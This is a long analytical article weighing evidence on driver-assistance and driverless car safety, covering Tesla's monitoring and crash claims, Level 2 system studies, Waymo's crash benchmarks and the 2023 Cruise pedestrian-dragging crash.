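Tesla could have learned much more by giving the update to a random half of its fleet first. It could then have compared the two halves on how late drivers braked and how often they crashed, over the same weeks and on similar roads. Carmakers routinely release software in stages, so they could run such a trial for any change to an alert timer.

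Tesla has since moved towards allowing more phone use, at least with Full Self-Driving. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that the latest version let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state.

Relaxing the checks when traffic is light can be dangerous, even though drivers then have less to watch. In San Antonio, the quiet road made the stopped Honda more surprising but no less dangerous. A deeper problem with letting the car decide when the driver may look down is that, if its sensors miss an obstacle, the same error that makes the driver's help necessary can also make the road seem clear enough for texting.

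### Looking at the road and seeing the hazard

The case for better monitoring is that people can't respond to what they don't see. In the Volvo test-track experiments, reminders got drivers to watch the road more, which supports part of that case, but more than a quarter of those drivers still hit the obstacle. The experiments can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the car braked by itself in the version without reminders.

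Suppose a driver is looking at the road for 80% of the moments when the car fails, and then gets each of the four remaining steps right 95% of the time. This driver misses 35% of the failures. A perfect gaze monitor would cut that to 19%. No gaze monitor could cut it further, because the remaining misses happen when the driver is looking but doesn't understand, doesn't act or acts too late.

The real gain could be smaller, because a driver who looks up only to stop a chime may take in less than one who looks up out of concern, and would then do worse at the later steps. It could also be larger if frequent reminders convince drivers that the car needs their supervision. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger over months of ordinary driving.

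The evidence so far suggests that monitoring restores some of drivers' ability to notice problems, mainly by preventing very long looks away from the road. It has done less for drivers who look away but keep glancing up, or who watch the road but expect the car to cope. A stricter timer can help with the glancing, but it can't do much about the expectation, which comes from thousands of miles in which the car has done so.

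Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Most lane-centring systems hold the car firmly in the middle of the lane. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB describes, studied systems that yield to a light touch and let the driver share the steering. Drivers can feel that these systems follow the lane less precisely, which discourages them from relying too much on the automation. The NTSB considers designs that keep drivers involved a stronger approach than warnings, since telling people to pay attention has had limited success.

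Shared steering works only if the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but the San Antonio driver's hands were off the wheel and the Philadelphia driver was leaning on it with her forearms. But carmakers are selling hands-free driving. BlueCruise users passed a billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026 (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Ford's next version will also handle motorway interchanges and merges (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*), so drivers will have even less to do while still having to supervise.

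## Do supervised systems prevent crashes overall?

A driver who misses some of the car's failures may still crash less often with automation than without it, because the car also prevents some of the driver's mistakes. Whether that happens depends on how often the car fails. In 2025, manually driven Teslas in North America had an airbag crash about once every 2 million miles. Suppose a Tesla driving itself would have one every 10,000 miles if nobody stepped in. Its driver would have to catch all but one in 200 of those failures to match the manually driven cars. With a miss rate of 7%, as in Nkusi and colleagues' barricade experiment, the car could fail that badly no more than once every 140,000 miles to match them.

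Researchers don't have either number for the cars on sale, so they compare crash rates with and without the automation.

### What else can lower a crash rate

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, which companies don't have to give NHTSA. Even an accurate rate can mislead, because drivers choose where to use the system, and most use it on the safest roads. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS, reports that interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. People who pay extra for automation may also drive differently from people who don't, and their cars are usually newer.

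Newer cars also come with crash-avoidance features, which are hard to separate from Level 2 automation because carmakers tend to sell them together. Automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent, and lane departure prevention steers the car back when it drifts. Both can work while a person drives by hand. A Level 2 system works continuously, using adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

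The crash-avoidance features make a large difference by themselves. PARTS, a US partnership that combines carmakers' equipment records with police reports, studied cars from model years 2015 to 2023 in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Cars with automatic emergency braking had up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with the largest effect in the newest models. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, found that bundles of such features on Mazdas cut insurance claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). The bundles HLDI (2025) compared include adaptive cruise control and lane departure prevention, but not lane centring. A study that compared a car with all of this equipment to an old car with none could easily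 attribute the effect of the emergency brakes to the automation.

### Does lane centring add anything?

In 2021 HLDI tried to isolate the effect of Level 2 systems by comparing cars of the same models with different equipment. It studied 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, some with a Level 2 system called ProPILOT Assist, and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, some with one called Driving Assistant Plus. The most relevant insurance claims were for damage to other people's vehicles, which a driver who hits the car ahead has to pay for.

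IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer of these claims, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor lane centring reduced them further. BMWs and Minis had 13% fewer with warning and emergency braking, and 25% fewer when they also had adaptive cruise control. Lane centring again made no significant difference. The extra reduction with cruise control may have come from emergency braking, because BMW gave those cars a more capable emergency braking system.

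Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of a motorway system, because many come from low-speed bumps and they don't show what kind of road the car was on. Cicchino therefore used police reports on the same models from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes in which the studied car hit the one in front and crashes in which a car left its lane unintentionally. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

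The table compares cars that had Level 2 automation with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, Nissan Rogue | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Lane departure, Nissan Rogue | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
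| Lane departure, BMW and Mini | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | 21% lower, not significant |

The reduction in crashes for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist was at least as large on slow roads as on motorways. Yet below 37 mph the system can centre the car only when it is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets. Something else about these cars or their owners was therefore probably preventing crashes.

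Better headlights may partly explain why Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer lane-departure crashes. On motorways, they had 43% fewer in the dark but only 13% fewer in daylight, and they were more likely to have the better of Nissan's two kinds of headlight. However, IIHS has found that better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain the whole difference.

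The comparison with slow roads also has a weakness, because odometers record total miles, not miles on each type of road. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist did a larger share of their driving on motorways than other drivers, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads and more on motorways per total mile driven, even if the system had no effect. That would exaggerate the reduction in crashes on slow roads and hide part of any benefit on motorways.

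### How a real benefit could stay hidden

Both HLDI and Cicchino compared cars that had the equipment, without knowing whether drivers had switched it on. Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Owners of 28% of the GM cars with Super Cruise never used it.

If a system halved crashes while it was on, but drivers used it for only 20% of their motorway miles, cars with the system would have just 10% fewer motorway crashes. The BMW estimate is compatible with that, but also with no benefit or some harm. So these studies are good evidence that fitting early Level 2 systems didn't greatly reduce crashes, but weak evidence about how a system affects crashes while it is on.

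The evidence on Super Cruise has the same gap. One study that Cicchino cites compared GM cars with and without it on motorways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Another found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than when people drove by hand in similar conditions, which might mean fewer close calls.

A system for motorway driving also can't prevent many crashes. Moore's HLDI presentation *ADAS and Automated Driving* (2025) reports that rear-end and lane-departure crashes on interstates accounted for only 6% of US crashes and 7% of road deaths in 2022. If drivers used a system for half of their interstate miles and it prevented half of those crashes while it was on, it would prevent 1.5% of all crashes.

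IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats. That is reasonable for the systems it studied, but they were early designs that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also drives on city streets, where it could prevent or cause many more crashes.

### What Tesla claims

Early in 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions for Full Self-Driving over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

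The European figures are newer and much less certain. EVwire, a trade publication, reports that Tesla's claimed advantage there fell from 5.2 to 4.1 times as the distance driven grew from 65 million to 102 million kilometres. At the North American rate, cars would have only about 12 major collisions in 102 million kilometres, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

In 2025 Tesla executives said that cars using Full Self-Driving were up to ten times safer than human drivers. The company has since claimed that they are about seven times safer, or have 85% fewer crashes. These claims compare Teslas with the average US vehicle. Tesla also compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas, which shows a smaller advantage but is much easier to defend.

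### Comparing Teslas with the average car

In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's statistics, in which 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed the company's method. The largest error they found was that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which aren't severe enough to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national count, and Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. The same correction would reduce the newer sevenfold claim to a little over twofold.

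Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but it defends its choice on its website. It considered three federal databases and chose the one whose crashes were closest in severity to its own. The main alternative covers all crashes reported to police, about 72% of which only damage property. The similarity in severity does not explain why Tesla counted every crash in the database it chose, since that database records which crashes involved airbags.

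Vehicle age also favours Tesla. Reuters gives an average age of 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US vehicles. Tesla's own data suggest how much this could matter. In 2025, its early cars without active safety features, such as emergency braking, had major collisions 2.3 times as often per mile as manually driven Teslas with those features. Differences between the drivers may explain some of that gap, and the older group had only 189 major collisions. Drivers' ages have a smaller effect. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023), which analysed Tesla's earlier safety reports, estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's crash rates by 11%.

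Missing data are harder to assess. In the June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey, the two senators said that several fatal crashes had reportedly disabled the equipment that sends Tesla its data. If Tesla never learned of one major collision in ten, its true crash rate would be 11% higher than the published one. Nobody outside the company knows the share it misses. The national figures also omit crashes that people don't report to the police. Tesla cites estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the average car look safer than it is.

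These problems make the whole comparison doubtful. If Full Self-Driving has a major collision every 5.3 million miles and the corrected advantage is a little over twofold, the average US vehicle has an airbag crash roughly every 2.3 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have one about every 2 million miles. It would be surprising if new cars with emergency braking crashed slightly more often than cars three times their age. More likely, police records and Tesla's sensors don't count the same crashes. Tesla rightly calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one.

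### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

Comparing Teslas with one another largely removes the problem of airbag and tow-away crashes, and also the problem of missing data if crashes with and without the automation are equally likely to go missing. It does not correct for differences in the roads driven, which accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Autopilot.

Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021 implied that cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than those using only active safety features. But in a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand. Goodall treated these fast roads as motorways and used a national driving study to estimate that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile elsewhere. If the crash rate on motorways is 1, the mix of roads alone gives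 these expected rates:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

By hand: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Because of the roads where drivers used it, Autopilot would have appeared to cut crashes by 37% even if it had prevented none. After adjusting for those roads, Goodall found that the apparent reduction fell from 43% to 10%.

Tesla has since published enough detail to make a similar adjustment for Full Self-Driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard that supports its case for European approval, gives miles and major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 for four types of road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, took part in an audit of the data. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are busy streets within a town. The figures for manual driving below are for Teslas with active safety features.

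| Road type | Share of Full Self-Driving miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterials | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collectors | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

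Full Self-Driving's overall rate is 61% lower. But if the manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as Full Self-Driving, with their own crash rate on each, they would have had

0.631 × 0.213 + 0.105 × 0.459 + 0.221 × 0.760 + 0.043 × 0.999 = 0.394

major collisions per million miles. Against that figure, the advantage is 49%. It shrinks much less than Autopilot's did because drivers also use Full Self-Driving in towns. It is unlikely to be a matter of chance either, since Full Self-Driving had significantly fewer major collisions on all four types of road.

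### How much of the 49% could be real?

Tesla looks back only five seconds before a crash, compared with NHTSA's 30, so it could miss some crashes that began with a mistake by the car. About 350 major collisions would have to be misclassified to cancel the whole advantage, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla counted for Full Self-Driving. In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, a five-second window could have missed 12 of the 55 crashes in which drivers had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. If Tesla missed the same proportion of major collisions with Full Self-Driving, the advantage would fall from 49% to about 34%. The real effect is probably smaller, because in many crashes the driver never takes over.

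The conditions in which people use the system could matter more. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures don't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as roadworks. These can differ even between drivers on the same type of road. Suppose crashes are three times as frequent in hard conditions, which account for 40% of the miles people drive by hand but only 10% of their miles with Full Self-Driving. That difference alone would make the system's crash rate a third lower. Together with the pessimistic guess about the five-second window, it would reduce the system's advantage to about 2%.

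Those shares are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The figures could instead understate the benefit of Full Self-Driving if people switch it on when they are tired, drunk or want to use their phones, because it would then be taking over some of the most dangerous miles.

The cars may differ too. Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving cover only cars with its Hardware 4 computer, introduced in 2023. The manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, about as much as Tesla says its whole US fleet drives in that time, so it must include many older cars. Some of the 49% difference could come from newer brakes and sensors.

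Tesla also reports that automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often per mile with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. These activations are far more common than crashes, and the lower rate suggests that the system does prevent some close calls. But it is weak evidence about the failures that a human backup is there to catch. If the cameras don't detect an obstacle, neither Full Self-Driving nor the emergency brakes may respond to it, so this measure could miss the most dangerous errors.

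Tesla's crash figures have been unreliable before. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) examined a revision that merged Tesla's figures for manual driving with and without active safety features. In 8 of the 11 quarters he could compare, the merged crash rate was higher than both original rates, which an average of the two cannot be unless the underlying data also changed. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and other errors, but Goodall could not reproduce the result. The error matters because automation looks safer when the crash rate for manual driving is set too high. The 2025 dashboard reports the two groups separately, so it avoids this particular problem.

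Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected Tesla's claims altogether in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (November 2025), arguing that they had too many flaws to support any useful conclusion. That is fair for the claim of a sevenfold advantage. The comparison by road type is more informative, and its advantage would disappear only if several unfavourable assumptions were all true. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data can't rule out either, and only Tesla has the records of weather, traffic and late takeovers that could narrow the range.

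## How safe are cars with nobody at the wheel?

Tesla does not publish the records that could show how much its supervised system helps. Waymo publishes far more about its driverless cars, including its mileage in each city, a list of the crashes it counts, and the method it uses to compare its cars with human drivers. Anyone can match the list against the crash reports that NHTSA releases under the Standing General Order.

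### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In late November, the figures through June were still the latest available. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. The table converts the published rates and percentages into numbers of crashes.

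| Outcome | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

These figures include crashes that someone else caused. Waymo has an advantage on injury crashes in every city, ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

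There were only three serious crashes, so luck could have affected the count. The true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. The range for injury crashes is narrower, at 79% to 85%. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report.

The figures Waymo (2026) published in June for the first 220 million miles also imply three serious crashes. So the next 51 million miles apparently added none, when average drivers would have had about eight. But police reports are most likely to be missing for the most recent crashes.

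### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Robotaxi companies report minor crashes that human drivers would not report to the police, so Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on crashes that involve an injury or an airbag deployment. It bases the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

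It then counts the vehicles in those crashes rather than the crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

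Waymo next adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so if the robotaxis do half their miles downtown, downtown crash rates get half the weight. Finally, Waymo raises the injury benchmark by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

The correction is easy to question because it applies a national estimate to five particular places. Without it, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag benchmark, and its advantage there is still 82%, so the overall result doesn't depend much on the correction.

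### What independent researchers found

IIHS, the insurers' research body that found little benefit from early Level 2 systems, has checked Waymo's record by a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes.

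Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time. Human drivers in the same urban areas would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

This is less than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two benchmarks are very different in San Francisco. The table compares the benchmarks in injury crashes per million miles, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

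| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

IIHS's benchmark covered the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and many suburbs, whereas Waymo's gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. This is probably why IIHS found an advantage of only 35% in San Francisco for police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Waymo's benchmark should match its routes better, but it relies more on modelling. If Waymo had used IIHS's San Francisco figure and kept its own correction for unreported crashes, its advantage on injuries there would be about 64% instead of 90%.

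The IIHS researchers also had to rely on judgment. As a check, they searched the database for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had rated "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "noes". They took this as evidence that their method was conservative. But most crashes were "noes", so these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted to the same extent, its advantage would be 64%, which is still large.

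Liability insurance claims provide another check on safety and also reflect blame, because people make them when they hold a driver responsible for a loss. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and, according to Waymo, found property damage claims 88% less frequent and injury claims 92% less frequent.

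The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found reductions of 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage. This study is less independent than the IIHS study because Waymo collaborated on it.

### Which crashes become rarer

Driverless cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues sorted Waymo's crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types.

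The newer data show a similar pattern. Average drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, such as running off the road into a pole, and Waymo had none. Drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone probably cause many of these. But rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead. If single-vehicle crashes are 10% of human drivers' crashes but 4% of robotaxis' crashes, then robotaxis crash differently from human drivers, even if nobody knows how far the robotaxis drove. This method can include every company, but it can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often overall.

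Jang used a language model to classify the written reports and compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. The ratio was 0.23 to 0.46 for crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic.

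The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the database has no field that can confirm how the model classified them. But misclassification could explain the whole difference only if the model had missed more than half of all turning crashes, and Kusano and colleagues' result for junctions is in the same direction.

Jang also found that for every 100 crashes in which a driverless car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which one hit the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the ratio was 14 to 100, but it was based on so few crashes that it could plausibly be as high as 45 to 100.

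The low ratio mainly reflects good driving by the robotaxis. Frequent abrupt braking could also produce it, but then other drivers would hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones. Teoh and colleagues found that they did so 40% less often per mile, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, an estimate based on only two crashes.

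### Three traps in the federal data

Jang also identified three problems that could mislead anyone who uses NHTSA's robotaxi data.

Companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "remote". A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined, and could easily mistake Waymo's record for that of the whole industry.

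Whether a robotaxi was towed is a poor guide to how serious its crash was. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car because it can't continue driving itself, even if a person could have driven it. When Jang counted every crash with a towed vehicle as serious, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious.

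Driverless cars are also often empty when they crash, as they were in 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.

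### Testing the record

Empty cars also affect Waymo's injury rate. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars had been occupied and their crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of 75%.

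So empty cars account for only part of Waymo's apparent advantage. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

A more serious problem is that driving around empty adds traffic. Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If the same were true everywhere, a crash rate 68% lower per mile driven would be only 36% lower per mile driven with a passenger, although human taxi drivers also spend time without passengers. The whole benefit would disappear only if robotaxis drove about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

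All these comparisons, including the one by IIHS, also depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. But for its 64 crashes to match the human rate, Waymo would have to have driven only about 16 million miles, not the 50 million it reported.

Waymo also wrote the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read, and wording can influence how people or software classify a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified only seven of them from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the rear-end result. Companies have less room to influence, through wording, whether a crash is counted as one with an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital, which is a good reason to give those outcomes more weight.

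Crashes are more frequent late at night, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. That probably makes Waymo look worse than it should, since ride-hailing cars are busy at night. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

Waymo has driven few miles on freeways and publishes no comparison for them. In the urban areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Avoiding a stationary car while driving at 70 mph, as the cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia needed to, is a different problem from avoiding a cyclist at 25 mph, so success on city streets doesn't show that Waymo handles freeways equally well. Waymo's cars also haven't driven much in snow, which is rare in all five areas.

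The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. That is the right comparison for estimating how a robotaxi changes the danger on today's roads, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Researchers can count crashes that involve drunk drivers, but they can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or sober.

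A faulty software update could also affect every car at once, and a crash total covering hundreds of millions of miles would be slow to show it. The most recent quarter shows no sign of such a problem. Comparing Waymo's last two data releases suggests that its cars had roughly 30 injury crashes between April and June 2026, when average drivers would have had about 160.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

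Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's mileage can't show much about how often its cars are involved in them. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The estimate is rough because many of the human miles were on faster roads than Waymo usually drives on.

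Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, and reports three in total. If all three were fatal, the record would be weak evidence of an improvement, because a fleet with six expected fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by luck. If none were fatal, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 400 times. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths.

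The reduction in serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because many of the same failures cause both. But an average can hide a rare fault that does great harm, as Cruise discovered.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green and both pulled away, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

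The woman crossed the Cruise car's lane first. During the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled.

The Cruise car's camera captured the collision from a few feet away. Its software had predicted paths on which the woman and the Nissan could collide, but it didn't account for that possibility. The car continued at about 18 mph and began to lose track of her.

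The impact sent the woman into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. Engineers calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered the lane, but it sent the command to brake only a quarter of a second before hitting her.

No human driver could have stopped in 0.78 seconds. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit the woman would have had 2.9 seconds, in which the driverless car travelled about 23 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 17 metres. An attentive driver might therefore have avoided her by recognising the danger earlier, even with much slower reactions than the computer's.

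The Cruise car stopped 1.8 seconds after it hit the woman, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was supposed to pull out of traffic after one of those. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera. The software never detected that a person was under the car. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software detected a slipping wheel. Without the slipping wheel, the car might have dragged her 100 feet.

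Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona, and none of them was watching the car continuously. They connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, which it could do without their permission.

The manoeuvre meant to serve as the car's own backup caused further injuries. The engineers Cruise hired concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. A test operator would have had about seven seconds to brake while the car was dragging the woman. So a person on board could probably have prevented or shortened the dragging, even if they had failed to avoid the first impact.

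### A rare fault in a large fleet

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. It estimated that a fault in the software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If every such collision seriously injured someone, this fault alone would add 0.01 to 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. The upper figure is nearly half the rate of 0.21 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

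A small fleet could easily drive for years without encountering a fault that rare. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so such a fault would appear once every two and a half to 25 weeks. Rare faults therefore appear sooner in a larger fleet, but people on the road are exposed to them until they are found.

Cruise's record had shown some warning signs before the October crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the first driverless miles in San Francisco, about 1 million by Waymo and 750,000 by Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. After the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

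Cruise made the consequences much worse by how it reported the crash. Early on, it told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but didn't mention that the car had then dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise acknowledges that this omission was among the stated reasons. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

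The omission also matters for the crash statistics, which depend on companies describing their own crashes honestly. Waymo uses police reports for its most serious crashes, which gives some protection because the police have also recorded what happened.

### Harm without a collision

Crash rates leave out some of the harm that driverless cars can do. Koopman describes how Cruise's cars repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews and blocked traffic in San Francisco before the October crash. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death doesn't appear in any of the crash rates above. The rates also don't include cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars have done, unless it hits someone.

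Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. But if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits somebody else, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison because nothing touched its car. This matches police data, which also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. However, if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do, applying the same rule to both would miss more of the harm caused by robotaxis than by human drivers.

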